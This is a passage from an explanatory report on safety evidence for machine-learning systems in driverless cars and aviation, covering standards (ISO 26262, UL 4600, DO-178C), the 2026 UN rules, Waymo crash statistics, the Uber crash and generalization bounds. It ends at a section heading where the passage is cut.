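Mobileye still makes different claims about driving decisions and perception. Its safety methodology page, as of August 2026, gives the goal for driving decisions as "zero events", because Mobileye holds that a car following RSS never causes an accident. For perception, the goal is as long a mean time between failures as possible. Perception now has two subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar. Mobileye takes the probability of missing a critical object to be the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, without the earlier factor *c*.

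The numerical target has changed more openly. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask that the whole system fail no more often than human drivers do, and that it take no "unreasonable risk". By the 2017 paper's figures, matching human drivers means one fatal accident per million hours, a thousand times the original target. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not consider the human rate sufficient, since it includes people who drive drunk or text while driving. In a January 2025 talk, summarized in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Shashua gave the example of a baby lying on the road. He said this happens too rarely to affect the statistics, but people would not forgive a car that failed to stop.

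The second requirement is harder to check because it includes no number. The company must be open about where it sets the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk, so that outsiders can dispute it. The original target of one in a billion was easier to understand, but nobody could have shown that a car met it.

In May 2026 Mobileye announced that the German testing organization TÜV SÜD "certifies" its approach to safety. TÜV SÜD had spent a year reviewing the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities, and had recommended its safety management system as conforming to an EU regulation (Mobileye, 2026). The review did not establish whether perception failures are independent or how often the cars will crash.

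## Driverless car rules and crash statistics

Mobileye's promise to take no "unreasonable risk" uses the car industry's standard term. ISO 26262, a car safety standard first published in 2011, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if people would find it unacceptable in its context, by the moral standards of their society. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) still treats this as the established definition in car engineering, although it is older than the use of deep neural networks for driving. The definition gives no number or method, so it applies to both a brake circuit and a neural network, but the evidence that each is safe can be very different.

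### Four standards

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could cope. The last rating assumes a driver, whom a driverless car does not have. Hazards with the worst rating on all three go in the strictest of four classes, for which the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. For software, it prescribes design, review and testing methods instead of a failure rate.

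A learned component can cause a crash even when nothing has malfunctioned. A camera network may mistake a white lorry for bright sky while the hardware and code work as intended. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of harm, along with foreseeable misuse. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Engineers can redesign the system to handle a known hazard or exclude it from the operating domain. They have to look for unknown hazards by testing and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, because nobody can show that the search has found every hazard. The maker proposes the threshold for acceptable risk.

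UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL published in 2020, requires a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and well supported. It sets no minimum standard for how well the vehicle drives. Loba and colleagues cite the view that companies can interpret ISO 26262 as allowing them to finish the safety case just before release, whereas UL 4600 allows them to build the whole development around the safety case. The order matters because engineers who collect their evidence first tend to write an argument that fits it.

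The newest of the four, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI in road vehicles and guides makers in building a structured safety argument for a learned component. According to Loba and colleagues, the standard treats this as work that continues throughout the system's life. Makers have to justify their choice of training and test data as well as their design. But there is no formal specification of a pedestrian, and the standard cannot supply one, so most of the evidence about perception is still empirical.

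The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable" more definitely, saying that a fully automated vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria, taking accident data into account, and declares that the vehicle meets the standard. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion, but the maker may use others. By the 3/*n* rule, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with driving data alone.

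### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. It passed them as UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, and as Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. CTV News reported that all the major car markets backed the rules, although the United States, Canada and China are not party to the 1958 agreement and voted only on the 1998 version.

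Older vehicle rules often rely on pass-or-fail tests. For example, UN Regulation 13-H requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres in the basic brake test. A pass is also only empirical evidence, since a few stops on a dry track show little about how the car would brake with worn tyres on ice. But any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement, and the result is hard to dispute.

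The new rules contain few tests of this kind. In March 2026 a co-chair of the group that drafted them told the Forum that they rely more on three other things than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026):

- a *safety management system*, meaning audited company procedures that cover the vehicle from development to retirement;
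- a safety case, which must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk;
- *in-service monitoring*, in which the maker tracks its vehicles on the road, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities.

Makers must still define the operating domain, including its roads, weather and traffic, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that their simulators are credible. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes some of the draft's driving requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken alone, this reads like a worst-case guarantee, because it allows no exceptions and mentions no probability, but the maker has to demonstrate only that the residual risk is acceptable, with an argument that may consist largely of test results. Sidley also notes that the draft sets no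 objective, quantitative performance requirements. The requirement is further limited to collisions that the system causes, much as Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is limited to collisions for which the car is to blame.

Regulators made this change openly. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group contributed to the rules, called the safety case and learning from deployment "a departure from traditional vehicle regulations". The change makes sense because a fixed set of track tests would cover very few of the situations a driverless car will meet, and makers could tune their software to pass. A safety case can address far more, but approval then depends on how well an official can judge a long technical argument.

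Press reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, while CTV News quoted an official who expected January 2027. The treaty procedure supports the later date, because the United Nations (2026) notified member states of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month objection period. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027. The global technical regulation has no direct legal effect on drivers or manufacturers. Each country decides whether to put it into national law, and Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not.

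### The competent and careful driver

The main standard in Regulation 185 is that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on Britain's own safety principles, also discusses this phrase at length.

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier considered three possible standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. A car could meet one of these standards and fail another. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua noted, so a car could be much safer than average and still hit cyclists whom a careful driver would have seen.

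The careful driver is therefore the stricter standard, but it is harder to measure. Police and insurers record how often drivers crash, but nobody keeps separate records for careful drivers. People in the government's workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and explained it by describing good driving behaviour rather than crash rates. When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The Department for Transport proposes to keep it, partly to match the UN rules and partly because nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured.

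The UN's drafting group has left much of the interpretation to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal for the group's guidance, under which manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine and apply the careful driver standard. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver, compare it with a list of expected behaviours, or combine several methods, with no method presumed better than the others. Two companies could therefore make the same claim about the careful driver but mean different things.

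Some gaps were already visible before the regulation took effect. In autumn 2026 Britain submitted a list of mismatches in the text, including requirements with no provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan raised the problem of *end-to-end* driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to the choice of manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decision or find the cause of an accident. The model also lacks the boundary between perception and planning that Mobileye's proof depends on. Engineers can still add a rule-based filter, but the filter then needs to get the positions of other road users from a source other than the model.

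### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In-service monitoring will produce crash statistics, and a much-quoted calculation shows how many miles they need. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published it in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet must drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

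without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Testing a fleet that does have accidents takes much more driving, because testers must distinguish its accident rate from the human rate. The last column of the table gives the distance a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is better than human drivers, if its true accident rate is 20% lower than theirs.

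| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to show an improvement of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release and would need other methods. Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. CTV News cites an estimate of 8,000 driverless taxis in China and the United States in 2025. At the RAND pace, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about two months and 11 billion in a little over six years. But the cars belong to several companies and run different software. They are already in public use, so their miles cannot serve as a test before release.

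### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The human benchmark came from police records in the same areas and left out motorways. The study counted every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was to blame.

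Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent than the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because there were only two of these crashes, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers. The Department for Transport quotes reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

Even the lower end of the interval is a large improvement, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of benchmark is more open to doubt, because many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, while American rules require Waymo to report even small ones. The researchers therefore raise the human rates for less serious crashes, using national estimates of how many go unreported. Serious injuries need less correction because the police record most of them.

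Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance. The reductions of 88% and 92% were nearly as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with drivers of recent car models, so newer brakes and airbags explain little of the difference. Swiss Re supplied the claims data for human drivers, but Waymo supplied the mileage and claims for its own cars, and Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

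Researchers without ties to Waymo have had less detailed data. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human drivers in most similar situations, but about five times higher odds at dawn or dusk and about twice the odds during turns. A good average can therefore hide conditions in which a system does badly. The data came from several companies and included many cars with a person at the wheel, so these figures do not describe Waymo's service.

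Other critics accept the average crash figures but argue that a lower average is not enough. Koopman and Widen list lower overall risk as one of several criteria for a safe vehicle. A maker should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and its cars should not drive negligently. A human driver with a clean record who runs a red light and hits someone is still liable, and on this view the same should apply to a company whose cars have a good average. The EU's definition, which adds up the risk to occupants and everyone else, would permit more cyclist deaths if enough passengers were saved. Waymo's figures for cyclists and pedestrians suggest that this has not happened with its cars.

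The Department for Transport slightly overstates Waymo's results when it uses them to support its proposed standard. It writes that the fleet "caused an 85% reduction in serious injury crashes", but the study compared crash rates per mile. The study did not examine how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which also affects whether the taxis reduced the number of crashes in a city. The department acknowledges that the comparison is with an average driver, and that the results come from one company and might not apply in Britain.

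In 2022, Waymo published a comparison closer to what a careful-driver standard requires. Its researchers modelled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, and put this model into computer reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Arizona. In the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake, the model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This is the right kind of comparison, but the set of crashes was small, and the result depends on how realistically the simulation represents both drivers.

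### Deaths, new cities and new software

The comparison supports a claim about serious injuries in four cities over a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles waiting at traffic lights, one of them an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was standing still, so the crash is not evidence of how well it drives. A count of one death also leaves a wide 95% interval for the underlying rate, from about 4% to 900% of the human rate. By September 2025 Waymo's total had passed 127 million miles, but the expected number of deaths at the human rate was still only 1.4.

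Deaths may well fall along with serious injuries, because many of the same crashes cause both. This is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement, and it could be wrong if the system had a rare weakness that was usually fatal, such as failing to recognize a certain kind of obstacle at high speed.

A new city changes the operating domain. The four cities in the study have mild winters, so the results are weak evidence about safety on snow and ice. The study also excluded motorways. Waymo can argue that its cars have already moved successfully from the wide roads of Phoenix to the hills of San Francisco, but any such argument assumes that the next place differs in ways the software can handle.

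New software is a harder problem because it arrives every few weeks, so the 56.7 million miles combine many versions. Suppose one version drives 2 million miles before it is replaced. Human drivers would average about 0.46 serious crashes over that distance, so a version only as safe as they are would still have a 63% chance of having none. The pooled figure fairly describes Waymo's development process, including its tests before each release. Whether the current version is as safe depends on those tests, which outsiders cannot evaluate from the crash data.

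These comparisons also depend on public reporting. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the requirement for three years in a reduced form focused on the most safety-critical information. Companies would have less paperwork, but if they no longer have to report some minor crashes, outside researchers would lose data on the events frequent enough to reveal a change quickly.

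### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

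The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 43 miles per hour, the car was then more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in under 30 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to handle pedestrians outside a crossing.

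Uber's self-driving system recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because false alarms had been making the car brake unnecessarily. The design also ruled out full braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 15 miles per hour, but the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

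No component had failed and the software did what its designers intended, so this was the kind of harm that ISO 21448 addresses. The first version of that standard did not appear until the following year. The 2026 UN rules require a system that cannot avoid a collision to try to make it less severe, which is directly relevant to Uber's design.

Uber's case for testing on public roads depended on the operator stepping in when the software went wrong, but she was watching a video on her phone before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak supervision of its operators and for doing little about *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it had no safety plan for the programme and no dedicated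 safety manager. It also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber had left the operator's attention out of its safety argument, although the rest of the argument depended on it. Arizona had not asked for such an argument, and federal rules did not require one. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments, which NHTSA would then evaluate. Eight years after the crash, NHTSA still relied on voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update that may include a chapter on safety cases.

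### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Cameras on Austin's school buses had been recording similar cases, and by late November the school district had counted 19 since the school year began.

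In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and reported no injuries. A software recall like this requires no visit to a garage, and Waymo had already sent out a corrected version in November. But Austin's cameras recorded further violations after the correction, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

None of these events would have appeared in a table of crashes. When Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, announced the recall, he said the company's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars pass stopped buses illegally. Children step out from behind a stopped bus only a small fraction of the time, so a car could break this law for years before it hit a child, and its crash record would look excellent until then. The authorities learned of the problem because Austin had put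 cameras on its buses to catch human drivers.

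## Aviation certification and machine learning

An airliner needs *certification*, a regulator's formal finding that it meets the applicable safety rules, before it can carry passengers, whereas driverless taxis carried passengers for years before the UN adopted rules for them. So aviation regulators had to decide what evidence they would accept for a neural network before an airline could rely on one. They worked largely in public, and said early on which of their existing methods would not work for neural networks.

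### How DO-178C assures software

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE publishes the same text under the name ED-12C, and US and European regulators accept it. Before anyone writes code, engineers ask what would happen if the software's function failed, and the worst outcome sets the software's *design assurance level*. The levels for an airliner are as follows.

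| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the whole function, per flight hour | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | One in a billion | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | One in 10 million | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | One in 100,000 | Every statement |
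| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | One in 1,000 | No requirement |
| E | None | None | No requirement |

At levels A to C, developers trace each requirement to the source code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement. They base their tests on the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests run. A line that no test runs indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or unnecessary code.

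Suppose a program must sound a warning when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and its landing gear is up, but the programmer has written "or" instead of "and". Level B requires tests that produce both outcomes, warning and no warning. One test with both conditions true and one with both false are enough, and the faulty program passes both. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. One of these tests has the aircraft below 1,000 feet with its gear down, and the faulty program fails it by sounding a warning.

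### Why software has no failure rate

The limit of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which gives one in a billion for each.

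Engineers check the limit by combining the failure rates of hardware. If two flight computers each break down once in 100,000 hours, and either can fly the aircraft alone, both break down in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A bug in the program that both computers run could disable them together, but the calculation doesn't include such bugs. Since testing cannot establish a software failure rate that low, regulators accept the omission if the developers meet the 71 objectives for level A.

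### Full coverage from a single test

The program that runs a neural network is short, because every layer repeats the same simple arithmetic. Developers can trace and test that code like any other. But the weights determine whether the code finds runways or reads handwriting, and no written requirement explains the value of any one weight.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every input runs through the whole network. A network with random weights would score just as well, so coverage gives an inspector almost no information.

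Training data partly replace requirements. The National Academies committee calls this kind of specification permanently incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between the examples, and safety depends on that assumption. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. In conventional software, an inspector could find and delete an unwanted rule like this, because it would be code with no requirement behind it. In a network, the rule is spread over weights that also help to recognize real helicopters.

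### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the problem with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that develops camera systems for aircraft. Their first study, published in March 2020, examined a neural network that guides a landing. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined one that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the *W-shaped process* that came out of this work.

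Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W-shaped process adds a second V for learning. Engineers specify the data, collect and label them, train the network and test it on data they set aside. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it performs as well there. Finally, an independent check confirms that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

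EASA calls the resulting confidence *learning assurance* and set out objectives for it in its 2021 and 2024 concept papers. An applicant must be able to trace each version of the network to the data and training run that produced it, although tracing each requirement to a line of code is no longer possible. Under another objective, LM-04, the applicant should provide quantifiable bounds on *generalization*, which is how well the network performs on inputs it has not seen. In its slides on the first study, EASA called a generalization guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of the concept. EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year project in which, according to the agency, Airbus Protect and two partners looked for concrete ways to meet the objectives.

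Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence for LM-04 as a mix of testing and theory meant to show that "the model will not fail under new inputs". A generalization bound cannot show this, because it limits only how often the network fails on average and so allows some failures.

### The price of a generalization bound

Let *p* be a network's true error rate and *q* the share of *n* test samples that it gets wrong. If the samples are independent and come from the conditions in which the network will work, Hoeffding's inequality states that

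Pr( |*q* − *p*| ≥ *ε* ) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²).

To keep this probability below *δ*, an engineer needs

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

samples. Estimating the error rate to within 0.001 at 99% confidence means *ε* = 0.001 and *δ* = 0.01, so *n* is 5.30/0.000002, or about 2.65 million. If the network gets 0.2% of these wrong, its true error rate is between 0.1% and 0.3% with 99% confidence. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the samples.

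Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when errors are rare, because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, about 4,600 samples with no errors are enough to support an error rate below 0.001 at the same confidence. But perception networks do make errors, so their developers can seldom rely on this smaller sample.

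The inequality also requires that the choice of network does not depend on the samples. Training breaks this rule, since it picks a network because it does well on the training data. A bound that uses those data has to hold for every network that training could have picked. With *M* candidates, the requirement becomes

*n* = ( ln *M* + ln(2/*δ*) ) / (2*ε*²).

Each ACAS Xu network is tiny, with about 13,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln *M* is about 288,000 and *n* rises to 144 billion. With a million training samples, the bound guarantees only that the true error rate is within 38 percentage points of the rate on the training data. Theorists have replaced ln *M* with subtler measures of complexity, but most of the resulting bounds are still too loose to be useful for large networks.

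A separate test set removes the extra term because its samples are not used in training. Engineers lose some of this advantage if they use the test scores to choose among networks. For 100 candidates the loss is small, and *n* rises from 2.65 million to 4.95 million. Retraining after examining the test failures is a bigger problem, because the new network then depends on the test data in a way the formula does not account for. Cima and colleagues warn that teams must control such comparisons carefully to keep their guarantees valid.

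### From test samples to flight hours

At 30 images a second, a camera collects 2.65 million images in about a day. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, so they are not independent samples. If the view changes enough to count as a new sample once a minute, collecting 2.65 million independent samples requires 44,000 hours of video, or five years of continuous flying.

The bound also assumes that the mix of conditions in flight matches the mix in the test data. Suppose that 1% of the test images show a runway against a low sun, and that the network fails on a tenth of those images and no others. Its error rate is 0.1%. At an airfield where half the landings face a low sun, the same network fails 5% of the time. The bound is still mathematically correct, but it does not apply to that airfield because the conditions there differ from the test data.

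Cima and colleagues treat a check on the incoming data as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee. An onboard monitor compares each input with the development data and rejects any that differ too much. The National Academies committee sees a circularity in this, because the monitor may be a learned component that also makes errors. A network also tends to learn only the features needed during training, so it may fail to distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones if they differ in other features.

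Safety targets are set per flight hour, while the bound on a network's error rate is per image. A network that examines ten images a second with an error rate of 0.001 makes 36 errors an hour. Tracking software can ignore isolated errors by combining successive images, but a network that misses an aircraft against a bright cloud will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. The chance of missing an aircraft in ten given images in a row is therefore much higher than the 10⁻³⁰ it would be if errors were independent. The safety assessment needs the rate of these runs of misses, and a test set contains far fewer of them than single images.

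Even so, this evidence includes a measured error rate for the software's behaviour, which DO-178C never required. An inspector can question the sample and assumptions behind that rate, but the figure is much too weak to support a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

### The rules in late 2026

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only *offline supervised learning*, in which a network trains on labelled examples before it flies and does not change afterwards, and it will not accept any learned component at level A or B. The FAA's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI, and the agency's first approvals are to cover only learned AI. The F-15's network, which adjusted its weights in flight, would not qualify under either policy.

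EASA writes general guidance first and applies it to products later, while the FAA prefers to start from products. The FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence each product needs in a document called an *issue paper*. In its roadmap, the FAA also tells engineers not to personify AI, because responsibility has to rest with the people who design it.

A joint committee of SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard that both agencies could accept, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It began by listing the shortcomings of existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The draft standard covers offline supervised learning up to level C, so developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B. The safety claim also changes. SAE International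 and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, states that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The National Research Council committee made much the same complaint about conventional software in 2007. The case is even stronger for learned components, because tracing and coverage reveal so little about them.

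| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March; EASA had yet to publish its responses in September |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Draft; comments closed on 12 August |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for case-by-case approval | Published in 2024; contains no detailed rules |
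| ARP6983/ED-324 | Offline supervised learning up to level C | Draft; publication due on 31 December |

Neither the rules nor the joint standard is finished. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described the proposed rules as the first of two stages. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the second stage, which will apply the general requirements to each branch of aviation, was still to come. The joint standard drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and missed a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard for the end of 2026 and a supporting document on use cases for mid-2027.

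A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment extends the agency's guidance to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. The agency's earlier papers relied on a person who could catch the network's mistakes.

EASA expects the proposed rules to "maintain the current level of safety", according to its page about them. Accident records will eventually show whether they do for a whole aircraft, but the comparison is hard to make for the software alone because the old method never gave a failure rate for the new one to match.

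### IEC 61508 and its AI companions

Outside aviation, many industries rely on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, from which car engineers derived ISO 26262. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from integrity level 1 to level 4, the strictest. For each level, its software tables rate techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation at level 1.

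This entry covers only programs that predict and correct faults while a system is running. It gives no guidance on, for example, a network that recognizes people near a robot arm. The standard's description of these programs mentions rules derived from the specification, which fits the expert systems of the 1990s better than a trained network. A developer who can justify the technique can still use it, because it is "not recommended" rather than prohibited. People sometimes read the entry as a ban on machine learning, which overstates both its scope and its strictness.

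A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), deals with such networks directly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, existing safety standards are sufficient. In the second, they are not, but developers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. In the third, no known set of methods is enough. The report separately classifies how a system uses the AI, from making safety decisions to having no influence on safety. This scheme draws finer distinctions than aviation's cut-off at level C, since it would treat a small network that engineers can fully analyse differently from a large one that they cannot. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC have since begun work on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply some.

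### Approved functions and waiting ones

In the FAA's best-known early case, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The company deliberately chose a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how the network could meet the rules. This settles how the network can be approved, but does not approve a product for a particular aircraft.

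The function was also easy to test. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing power, so engineers can run that algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for as many inputs as they like. Producing 2.65 million samples takes only computer time. A network that processes camera images has no such reference algorithm, so people have to label the images.

PilotEye, a camera system by Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne, has waited much longer for certification. It detects other aircraft, including gliders and drones that carry no transponder and that most electronic warning systems therefore miss. Avidyne's president told Aerospace Testing International that earlier neural networks had analysed engine data, but none had done a critical task in real time. The company applied for a certificate in December 2021, according to Future Transport News'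 *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that Daedalean expected approval by late 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits for level C, and gave the end of 2025 as the new expected approval date.

Delaying certification also carries a safety risk, because pilots without PilotEye depend on their own eyes to spot other aircraft. PilotEye can detect a small Cessna at two miles, which gives the pilots about 26 seconds to avoid a collision if two such aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each. When the system misses an aircraft, a pilot who is still looking out is no worse off than before. Regulators worry about pilots who have stopped looking, as the operator in Uber's test car had, and a good average detection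 rate does not show how often that will happen.

Excluding machine learning does less harm where a conventional method works. ACAS Xu went ahead with lookup tables, and engineers later found a way to compress them without a neural network. The case for waiting is strongest at levels A and B, where the exclusion is strictest, because no available test set comes close to demonstrating the required failure rates. The case is least certain at level C, where a useful warning system can spend years in audits while the rules for it are still in draft.

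Developers have adapted by keeping the pilot in charge. One of the ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026 organizes information and compares options for the crew, and Ryan quotes its maker as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Daedalean's technology may instead be used in unmanned aircraft. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that the aerospace company Destinus had agreed to buy Daedalean in 2025 and planned to use its technology this way. The FAA's roadmap describes unmanned aircraft as a good place to gain early experience because they carry no people, although they share airspace with aircraft that do.

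## How engineers and regulators notice or miss the change

Aviation regulators publicly identified which of their methods would fail for neural networks. In other fields, people kept using words like "safe" and "verified" for years after the evidence behind them had changed. Historians and sociologists have tried to explain how this happens, mostly by studying technologies without machine learning.

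### VIPER, the microprocessor sold as proved

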